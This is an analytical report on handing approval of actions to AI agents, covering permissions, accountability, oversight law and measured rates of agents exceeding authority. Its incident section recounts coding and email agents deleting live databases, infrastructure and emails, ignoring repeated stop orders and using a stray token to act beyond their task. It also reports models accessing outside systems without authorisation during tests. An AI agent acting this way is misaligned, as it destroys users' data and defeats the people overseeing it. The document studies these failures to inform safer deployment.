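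While a company requires approval, an agent's action takes effect only if the account permits it and the user agrees. After a handover, only the account's limits remain, so the agent can do more in practice even though nobody has changed its permissions. Suppose the agent uses the account of the refunds clerk, who can also edit suppliers' bank details because the clerk covers for a colleague every August. Under manual approval, the clerk would at least see a strange request to change those details, but after the handover only the agent's instructions prevent the change.

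Instructions don't reliably stop an agent from doing damage. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that had explicit safety rules but found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database. Brinsa concludes that the damage an agent can do usually depends on its access, which seems right. The case also shows that restricting employees' accounts isn't enough, since an agent can use any credential in a file it can read.

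Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, so approval prompts may never have justified giving the agent such broad access. Narrowing that access would help whether or not the organisation keeps the prompts.

To do that, the company needs to know which agents it has and what each one needs. Many companies don't know this. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives. About 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, and more than two-thirds said business units bypassed IT to adopt AI. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Salt Security, in which 32.9% of respondents had found unauthorised or badly configured MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools and data) in the past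 year. Both surveys measure untracked tools and connections, not inherited accounts, so they support the diagnosis only indirectly.

Salt Security found that 76.8% of organisations run agents that can chain actions across other agents and tools. This makes it harder to restrict an agent's access, because an agent that can't make payments itself may still be able to send one through another agent.

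### Who answers, who decides and who can stop it

A company can blame a clerk who approves a bad refund, fairly or not. If an AI agent issues the refund without human approval, the company has to decide who is responsible: the manager who removed the approval step, the team that configured the agent or the vendor that sold it.

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) suggests that responsibility for AI can be unclear in practice even when it has been formally assigned. In a survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, 98% said their organisation had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when asked which role was responsible for harm caused by agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

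The 17% figure shows that companies disagree with each other about who should be responsible, not that any particular company has no answer. Even if every company had one clear owner, the top answer could still be 17% if some chose the technology chief and others the head of risk or the business unit. Stronger evidence comes from the IBM Institute for Business Value, which reports that two-thirds of technology leaders said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they didn't fully control.

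Chandhu Nair, an executive at the home improvement retailer Lowe's, described the same difficulty at a conference in 2025. He compared building lots of agents to hiring lots of people "without an HR function" and said it was hard to trace who was responsible when something went wrong (Gerut, 2025, *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap*).

An organisation can be equally unclear about who is allowed to raise an agent's autonomy level. A programmer can do it by clicking "don't ask again", a manager by setting a higher refund limit, and a vendor by changing a default. The people who oversee AI may have little say. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that, of 1,667 surveyed executives responsible for AI strategy, governance or results, few controlled the investment decisions that determine where companies use AI.

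The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends that risk and compliance staff set the thresholds for review, business teams answer for the results, technical teams maintain shared controls such as logging, and an incident team keep the shutdown procedures ready. This division is sensible, but it leaves open who signs off on removing human approval for a particular task. If the business team does, it judges whether the agent is ready while also benefiting from the time saved.

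Somebody also has to be able to stop the agent. News stories and vendors often say that about a third of companies couldn't do so immediately. The figure comes from WRITER, which sells an AI agent platform and surveyed 1,200 top executives and 1,200 other employees with the research firm Workplace Intelligence in December 2025 and January 2026. In WRITER's press release, 35% of executives "aren't very confident" that they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent causing financial or reputational damage. WRITER's blog post *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) restates this as 35% who "couldn't immediately" do it. The web page for WRITER's full report, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), puts the share who "can't stop a rogue agent" at 23%.

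The 23% may be the executives who gave the most pessimistic answer, and the rest of the 35% may have been unsure. Either way, the survey measured executives' confidence. A finance chief may not know how to stop an agent that an engineer could shut down in a minute, and a confident executive may never have tried to stop one. A drill would be much better evidence than a survey of whether an organisation can stop its agents.

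In a Salt Security survey, only 17.5% of organisations could automatically stop an agent that was behaving unexpectedly. Most of the others had to take the whole application offline by hand. If stopping one agent means closing the refunds system to every customer, staff will probably hesitate while the agent keeps running. Only 12.5% of organisations could consistently trace everything an agent had done, from the first instruction to the final result.

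### More work than people can check

The usual argument about review capacity is that agents will make far more decisions than people can approve. The organisations surveyed by the IBM Institute for Business Value expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, up 38%, and the institute says each agent will make hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day.

How many is too many depends on how long a review takes and which decisions need one. At 100 decisions per agent, 1,661 agents make about 166,000 decisions a day:

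| What people review | Time per review | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 10 seconds | 58 |
| Every decision | 5 minutes | 1,730 |
| Only the 0.8% that are irreversible | 5 minutes | 14 |

The average organisation in the survey has about 33,500 employees, so it could assign 58 people to glance at every decision, but a glance catches very little. Carefully reviewing every decision would take about 5% of the workforce, while reviewing only the irreversible ones would take 14 people. That last figure assumes that 0.8% of decisions are irreversible, which is Anthropic's estimate for actions in its API sample. A company whose agents mostly send payments would have a much higher share. At 1,000 decisions per agent, all three staffing figures would be ten times as large. The institute is right that people can't properly check everything, but that doesn't justify ending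 checks on the few irreversible decisions.

Queues can cause long delays even before the work exceeds capacity. If a clerk can check $\mu$ refunds an hour and the agent sends $\lambda$ an hour, with random arrival and checking times, the average refund takes $1/(\mu-\lambda)$ hours to get through. For a clerk who can check 30 an hour, that average is ten minutes when 24 arrive each hour, but an hour when 29 arrive. Above 30, the backlog grows without limit. The manager then sees a fast agent, a slow clerk and angry customers. The manager can reduce the delay at once by having the clerk check each refund less carefully, or not at all, without any evidence that the agent has improved.

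Time saved by agents could go into checking their work, but it doesn't always. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* gives two examples. At Jotform, which makes online forms, about 20 customer service staff stopped answering customers and began reviewing the agent's conversations, looking for common problems and giving the agent new tools to solve them. At Amplitude, a software company, an agent handling simple IT requests freed 40% of the team's capacity, which the team plans to use to build more AI applications. Amplitude's plan would create more work to check without adding anyone to check it. Reviewing conversations afterwards, as Jotform does, works well where staff can correct a bad answer with a second message, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

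The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends replacing approval queues with limits that software enforces, such as restrictions on what an agent can reach and when it must stop. It reports that organisations with such controls run 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance, and that incident rates stay fairly flat in well-governed organisations as they add agents. However, running more agents could easily be the cause of the automated controls rather than the result, because a company with thousands of agents has little choice but to automate. IBM also sells software for governing AI. There is still a good case for enforced limits, because a $100 cap works as well on the ten-thousandth refund of the day as on the first.

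### Pressure to hurry and reasons to wait

Much of the pressure for speed comes from the top. In the same survey, 80% of technology leaders said their chief executive had ordered them to transform the business, while only 11% felt fully prepared for the number of agents expected over the next year. In WRITER's survey, 64% of chief executives feared losing their own job if they failed to lead the company through the change. Some 77% of executives said employees who didn't become proficient in AI wouldn't be considered for promotion, and 60% planned to lay off people who couldn't or wouldn't use it. Some employers, including Amazon, set adoption targets.

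At such a company, a careful reviewer who refuses an agent's actions can seem to be refusing to adopt AI. The benefits of a handover also arrive sooner than the costs. Suppose removing approval saves the shop $60 of clerks' time a day but adds a 0.2% daily chance of a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $100 a day, which is more than the handover saves. But the chance of getting through a year of 250 working days without the loss is $0.998^{250}$, or about 61%, so a manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings would probably benefit from the handover.

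Legal and security staff, by contrast, get much of the blame for an accident and little credit for faster work, so they may delay a handover even when the agent makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. According to EconoTimes, 75% of the executives in IBM's survey reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Dev Rishi of the security company Rubrik met executives from 180 companies in 2025. He told the conference that Gerut covered that security and governance were the main obstacles to wider use of agents. None of the 180 companies had reached what he called autonomous AI.

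Delay doesn't always make a company safer. If official approval takes months, a business unit may buy an agent without telling IT, and then nobody in security can limit its access. WRITER found that 67% of executives believed their company had already suffered a leak or breach because an employee used an unapproved AI tool. This is only what executives believe, and the explanation may be convenient for them, but it is plausible.

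In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, 56% of respondents said they continue within agreed risk limits when they want to deploy AI faster than their governance can adapt, while 33% delay. Continuing seems reasonable if the limits are well founded, but only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance.

IBM also found that 80% of executives had seen an AI-related incident reach their board or top management in the past year, and that only 40% of those organisations had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, notes that these figures are self-reported and not independently audited. IBM also counted data exposure and bad decisions by AI as incidents, so many cases may not have involved an agent. Some may have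 needed only a technical repair. The research firm Gartner expects governance failures to lead 40% of enterprises to demote or drop some agents by 2027, according to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*.

### What the trust surveys measure

The most quoted figure on trust is that 6% of companies fully trust AI agents with their core processes. It comes from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, which surveyed 603 people from the magazine's audience in July 2025. The sponsors were Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*).

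The question set a very high bar. To be in the 6%, a respondent had to say that the organisation *fully* trusted agents to run a core process from start to finish without help, such as buying supplies, from choosing a supplier to paying the final invoice. A company could reasonably let an agent reset passwords unsupervised and still be outside the 6%. Another 43% trusted agents with limited or routine tasks, and 39% with supervised uses or complex work outside the core. Only 8% didn't trust them at all. The survey is also well over a year old, and only 9% of respondents said their organisation had fully deployed agents at the time, so it is better evidence of caution in 2025 than of how much companies trust agents now.

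Surveys of readiness give quite different numbers depending on the question asked. Deloitte, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries.

| Survey | What respondents said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value | Fully prepared for the agents expected in the next year | 11% |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | Risk and governance controls fully ready for agents in core processes | 12% |
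| Deloitte | Has a mature governance model for agents | 21% |
| IBM, Europe and the Middle East | Governance designed to scale with agents | 37% |

In all four surveys, most organisations doubted their own preparations. But the surveys' sponsors sell products or services to unprepared companies, and terms like "mature" and "fully ready" are vague. An organisation that isn't ready to run thousands of agents may still be ready to let one pay $40 refunds.

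### What the law requires

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has given the clearest official US position on responsibility. On 25 September 2026, he argued that existing law already covers agents and that companies can't escape liability by treating them as independent actors. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly covers how they control agents.

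Ferguson also said that in cases where companies claimed to have lost control of their agents, audit trails had shown the agents doing what they were told. PocketOS is a counterexample, because its agent broke explicit rules. But people had left a powerful token accessible to it, and Brinsa argues that those who grant such access will be held responsible.

Ferguson's statement is a view about enforcement. As Brinsa notes, no new rule, statute or court decision backs it, and the outcome of any case would depend on its facts. Ferguson's view also may not apply to every kind of law. Zweifel-Keegan describes testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, partly because the main one requires a person to gain access intentionally.

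Ferguson's position in practice requires companies to keep records, though it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. Most organisations in Salt Security's survey couldn't consistently produce a complete trail.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific, but its oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists high-risk fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that refunds retail purchases. They can also cover general-purpose agents. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, under draft guidance, providers of agent platforms that want to avoid the stricter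 duties should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's article on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

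For most high-risk systems, the law requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that these dates apply both to companies that provide high-risk systems and to those that use them.

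The duty to remain aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A recruiter who must clear 300 applications by lunchtime can know about automation bias and still accept whatever the agent recommends.

A stop button is also little use against a fast agent. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took about nine seconds. A company can reopen a job application that an agent wrongly rejected, but if an action can't be reversed, overseers may have real control only if they must approve it beforehand, even though Article 14 doesn't explicitly require approval.

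## What happened when agents acted without effective approval?

Between December 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted part of a live Amazon service, more than 200 of a Meta researcher's emails, the servers behind an online school, and a small company's customer database. In all four cases, somebody had arranged, or thought they had arranged, for a person to approve any drastic action first. The accounts from the people and companies involved describe quite different failures. In one, the person who should have said no was present and let the agent go ahead.

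### Amazon's Kiro and the cost-tracking outage

Engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, on AWS's own systems. Two kinds of approval should have applied. An AWS spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. Kiro also normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

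In December 2025, an engineer ran Kiro with broader permissions than expected. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the agent then chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. This interrupted one service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours.

Amazon disputed the story in a public statement. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. It didn't say whether Kiro had deleted the environment, and it gave no details of the repair.

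These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A misconfigured role explains how Kiro could delete a live environment, but not why nobody objected. Kiro asks for approval by default, so either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed the setting. Amazon hasn't said which. OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a Financial Times report in which a senior AWS employee said engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention" and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

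If the employee is right, this was a premature handover, because the agent worked unsupervised on a live service and its permissions didn't limit the damage. The spokesperson called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That distinction is usually useful, but it doesn't help much here, because Kiro had its operator's permissions and the excess permissions seem to have let it bypass the two-person sign-off as well. If so, one configuration mistake increased both the agent's access and its autonomy, without anyone deciding to remove approval.

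An approver would probably have stopped the deletion, since engineers who review a change to a live service usually know what it should achieve. But a hurried reviewer might have thought the deletion sounded normal, because deleting and rebuilding a faulty environment is a common repair on test systems.

Amazon says it has since added many safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A role with narrower permissions would have prevented this deletion even if the reviewers had been careless.

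Amazon's sign-off rule followed separate outages on its shopping site in early 2026 and wasn't a response to Kiro's deletion. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several severe outages in one week in March, one of which blocked checkout, account access and pricing for six hours. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" tied to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information rather than faulty AI-written code.

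Fortune (2026) reported on 11 March that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's retail systems, planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The next day, Fortune (2026) quoted a note in which Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, which relays a Business Insider report, says the stricter rules were to last 90 days and cover roughly 335 critical systems.

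In the one retail incident that Amazon attributes partly to AI, a person acted on the AI's advice. The incident is evidence of how well people check AI advice, but not much evidence of how unsupervised agents behave. The new rule required a senior engineer to approve changes, adding a second person to a process that already had one. This could work well if senior engineers recognise risks that junior engineers miss, but approval fatigue could set in if they have to sign off on a long queue of changes every day.

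### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In early 2026 she was trying out the open-source agent OpenClaw as an email assistant. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

The arrangement worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and the agent gained Yue's trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February, she connected it to her real inbox, which was far bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software often uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a shorter summary. Yue says the size of the inbox triggered compaction and her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

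TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Willison reproduced Yue's posts with a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then repeated the order in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled the "nuclear option" for all mail older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

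That command moved messages to the trash, where mail services usually keep them for a while, so the loss may not have been permanent. The posts that Willison reproduced explain the failure but don't mention any new safeguard.

Yue never decided to let the agent delete mail without asking. But her approval rule was only a sentence in the agent's conversation, and it stopped working when that sentence disappeared. The agent also had wider permissions than the rule implied. It only needed to read emails to suggest which ones to delete, and with read-only access it couldn't have deleted any, even if it had lost all its instructions.

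Yue in effect handed over control too early when she connected the agent to her real inbox, despite several weeks of good results on a test inbox. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the condition that caused the failure. An afternoon of testing on a full-size copy of her mail would probably have taught her more than those weeks did.

This is also the incident in which requiring approval would most clearly have helped. Yue was paying attention and objected within about a minute of asking what was going on. If the software had held each deletion until she approved it, she would almost certainly have refused. Instead she had to supervise by watching, which failed because the agent didn't obey her messages and the only working stop control was in another room.

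### Alexey Grigorev's deleted infrastructure

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose courses have attracted more than 100,000 learners. He teaches Terraform, among other subjects. Terraform is a tool that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks from a written description. It records everything it has built in a state file. When someone tells Terraform to destroy a setup, it deletes whatever the state file lists.

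Grigorev described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post-mortem in his newsletter, alexeyondata, and later in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Terraform normally lets its user approve changes by listing them in one step and carrying them out in another. Grigorev let Claude Code run both steps, in the mode that skips permission prompts. Against Claude's advice, he had also put a new website into the same Terraform setup as his live course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

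On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was working on a new laptop and had left the state file, Terraform's record of existing systems, on the old one. Without that record, Terraform started rebuilding everything. Grigorev expected five or six new items, saw about a hundred, and stopped the agent, but it had already created some of them.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked the archive, and Grigorev didn't notice that the live platform's state file had replaced the one for the duplicates. The agent then suggested that telling Terraform to destroy everything would be simpler than removing the remaining items one by one. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent do it.

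The command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic backups together with the database. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. If they hadn't found it, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

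This was a premature handover by either test. Grigorev had no measurement of how often the agent made mistakes with Terraform, and a single command could reach everything he ran. Even so, if Claude Code had asked before running the command, he would very probably have clicked "allow". He was at the computer, understood what the destroy command does, and saw the agent propose it. In the interview he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it".

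Grigorev might have stopped the deletion if the request had been more informative. Earlier the same evening, he had caught a serious mistake when he saw a command's effect, a hundred new items where he expected six. Before the deletion, he saw only the command and a plausible reason for running it. Terraform normally lists everything it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but the timeline in Grigorev's post-mortem refers to an auto-approve command, which skips that step. A list that included the course database would have given him a reason to object. One incident proves little, but it fits the evidence that people miss dangerous actions when a prompt doesn't show their effects.

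Grigorev also told Rootly that he would never have made this mistake by hand, because he wouldn't have unpacked a live state file into that folder and then run the destroy command. He and the agent had each changed the setup while the other was busy, and he approved the deletion based on what had been true half an hour earlier. Bainbridge described a larger version of this problem in industrial plants.

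Grigorev doesn't blame Claude, and he still uses agents because they save him so much time. But they no longer run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and carries out every destructive action himself. On its own, that would be a modest improvement, since he had also approved the command that did the damage.

His other changes don't depend on his attention. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to shared online storage and set up backups that survive if the database is deleted. Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that the copy works. He also gave the new website its own Terraform project, but kept both projects in one AWS account because he works alone and didn't want the overhead. He accepts the remaining risk and admits he is probably still overconfident about Terraform.

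### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. Crane, the founder, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered.

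The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company relied on written rules in the project and on Cursor's safeguards. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and its published advice emphasises human approval for privileged operations.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. When it found that some credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database. The agent used a token that Crane had created for managing web addresses. Crane didn't know that the token could also delete data.

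The deletion also removed the backups that Railway stored in the same volume, and the newest backup PocketOS could access on its own was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data from its own copies. Anyone who reads only Crane's post could easily think the data was gone for good. The lasting damage was the disruption, which was still serious for small businesses on a Saturday.

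Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane says that every Railway token has full control of an account and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process didn't make clear which one to choose and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Neither disputes that a token for managing web addresses could delete a company's data.

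Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", which lists the rules it broke and admits that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation that may not match the process that led to the action. The quoted rule is also narrower than the confession suggests. It forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A sensible person would conclude that deleting a database was off limits too, but the rule doesn't mention databases. Rules in a prompt can fail because a model doesn't follow them, or because they were written to prevent a different accident.

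Letting an agent work unsupervised in staging is usually reasonable, since test systems exist so that mistakes do little harm. Here it was premature because staging wasn't isolated from the live system, so nothing limited the damage the agent could do.

It's hard to say whether an approver would have stopped the deletion. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and didn't show that it was live, so someone who thought the agent could reach only staging might well have approved it. But deleting storage is a strange way to fix a login problem, and anyone who read the request with any care would probably have asked why.

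Railway's fix avoids that uncertainty. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface that agents use took effect immediately. Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to the interface and to backups. With that delay in place, PocketOS could have undone the deletion that afternoon, whether or not anyone had approved it. Tom's Hardware also reports that Crane and Railway have been working together on further improvements.

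### Four faults that often occur together

The incidents involve four separate faults, and most of them had several at once.

| Incident | Access beyond the task | Instruction that no software enforced | Move from test to live | Backups lost with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro | Yes, a role that was too broad | None known | No | None known |
| Yue's inbox | Yes, could delete when asked only to suggest | Yes, "don't action until I tell you to" | Yes, from a small inbox to a large one | None known |
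| Grigorev's course platform | Yes, could reach every system he ran | Yes, "don't touch" production | Yes, when the state file changed | Yes |
| PocketOS | Yes, a token with account-wide power | Yes, the project's written rules | Yes, a staging task reached live data | Yes |

Excess access is the only fault present in all four incidents, which makes it look like the main cause, but the pattern partly reflects which incidents become public. If an agent ignores an instruction but has no permission to delete anything, no data is lost and nobody writes about it. Four published incidents can't show how often excess access leads to harm. They do show that narrower access would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage each time, including in Grigorev's case, where asking for approval would probably have changed nothing.

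Unenforced instructions are more misleading because they can seem to work for weeks before failing, as Yue's did. Such instructions are still worth giving, since a model follows them most of the time, but they shouldn't count as human approval when someone decides how much access an agent can safely have.

The move from test to live systems happened differently in each case. Yue made it deliberately, but didn't know which difference between the inboxes would matter. Grigorev didn't know it had happened, because the same command in the same folder had a different effect after the state file changed. At PocketOS, nobody moved the agent to a live system. A rule such as "no approval needed in test systems" would not have protected Grigorev or PocketOS, because neither the person nor the agent knew that the action would affect a live system.

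Missing backups made the day after the deletions more frightening, though they didn't cause any of the deletions. Grigorev and Crane both believed they had recent backups, but they got their data back only because, luckily for them, the hosting company held a copy they couldn't see. An independent backup would have kept the data safe, but the course platform would still have gone offline while Grigorev rebuilt it.

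Yue, Grigorev and Crane found out quickly, because emails were disappearing or a service had stopped. AI companies took much longer to discover similar conduct by their own unattended agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after a comparable disclosure by OpenAI, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed them, and two of the organisations did not notice until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

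### How often do agents exceed their authority?

Incident reports can't establish a failure rate, because nobody publishes the tasks that went well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies a large collection of users' reports of failures in work they had delegated to agents. In 7.5% of the reports, the agent had gone beyond the intended scope of the task, and in 4.2% it had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Only 1.2% involved an agent that asked when it should have proceeded. Complaints about agents that didn't ask were more than three times as common as complaints about agents that asked too much. But people are much more likely to report a deleted folder than an unnecessary question, so the true ratio of these failures could be very different.

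Measuring how often agents act without authorisation requires giving many agents the same tasks and counting the violations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, with a team from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. They started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised, and built 286 tasks from them, mostly by changing one feature of a case at a time. The tasks covered areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

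Each task specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the user's authority. In one example, the user asks an agent to work out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the right answer but also posts a reply from the user's account that contains sensitive code. Futurism reported that something similar happened at Meta in March 2026. An in-house agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer who had asked for it, and another employee acted on the answer, which contained inaccurate information.

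The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools), for a total of $286 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 = 6{,}864$ runs. They left the forbidden actions technically possible but made sure every task could be finished without them. Another model played the user. It replied only when the agent contacted it, and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed.

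Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task. It was also about the same overall at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

Changing only the harness could noticeably change how often a model exceeded its authority. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third. An error rate measured in one product may therefore not hold in another.

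The 19.2% rate that Zhang and colleagues report is better understood as how often agents exceed their authority when a task contains some pressure to do so. Every task in their study contains such pressure, and all are based on cases in which an agent really did overstep. Ordinary requests, such as fixing a failing test, may contain none, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. The study's design therefore doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them.

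The pressures in the study are realistic. One is a mass of material so large that an early instruction gets lost, which is close to what Yue described. Another is an authorised route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, much as Grigorev's agent took the simpler option of destroying everything at once. The study also includes attacks, in which someone plants instructions to mislead the agent. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under attack, so a company that tests its agents only against attacks would miss the more common problem.

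Testing only for damage would also miss many unauthorised actions. The researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused direct harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action caused direct harm and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Evidently, they weren't overstepping only in harmless cases. An unauthorised action that happened to do no harm is still a warning to anyone judging an agent's readiness by its record. If Yue's agent had deleted a few advertisements from the test inbox without asking, that would have been worth knowing before it got access to the real one.

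The study has other limits, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction. The researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so agents may have overstepped in ways that nobody recorded. The runs lasted about five minutes and at most 35 turns, and some failures appear only in long jobs. A model judged the results, though it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of the 100 runs they both assessed. Two people checked the quality of 35 of the 286 tasks and found few problems.

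Agents that contacted the user before finishing overstepped less often. They made contact in 31.8% of runs and overstepped in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of work. Asking may have prevented some of the oversteps, but agents may also have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easier to see. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the link as causal.

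The study's simulated user was also unusually good at reviewing requests, because it never got tired and was instructed to refuse every forbidden action the agent raised. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the overreaching ones. If the agents in the study had asked before every overstep and received answers like those, the share of runs with an unauthorised action would have fallen from 19.2% to roughly 8%. That would be an improvement, but a person would have approved the remaining actions, as happened with Grigorev's deletion.

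## Do incidents lead organisations to withdraw their agents?

Alexey Grigorev still uses coding agents after one of them deleted his course platform, and Amazon responded to its outages with stricter sign-off rules rather than a ban on AI-assisted changes. Neither case fits the common claim that companies that remove human approval too soon end up abandoning agents. The claim has some basis, since people who see an algorithm make a mistake often stop relying on it. An early 2026 survey also seems to support it, as 74% of companies said they had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that was already dealing with customers.

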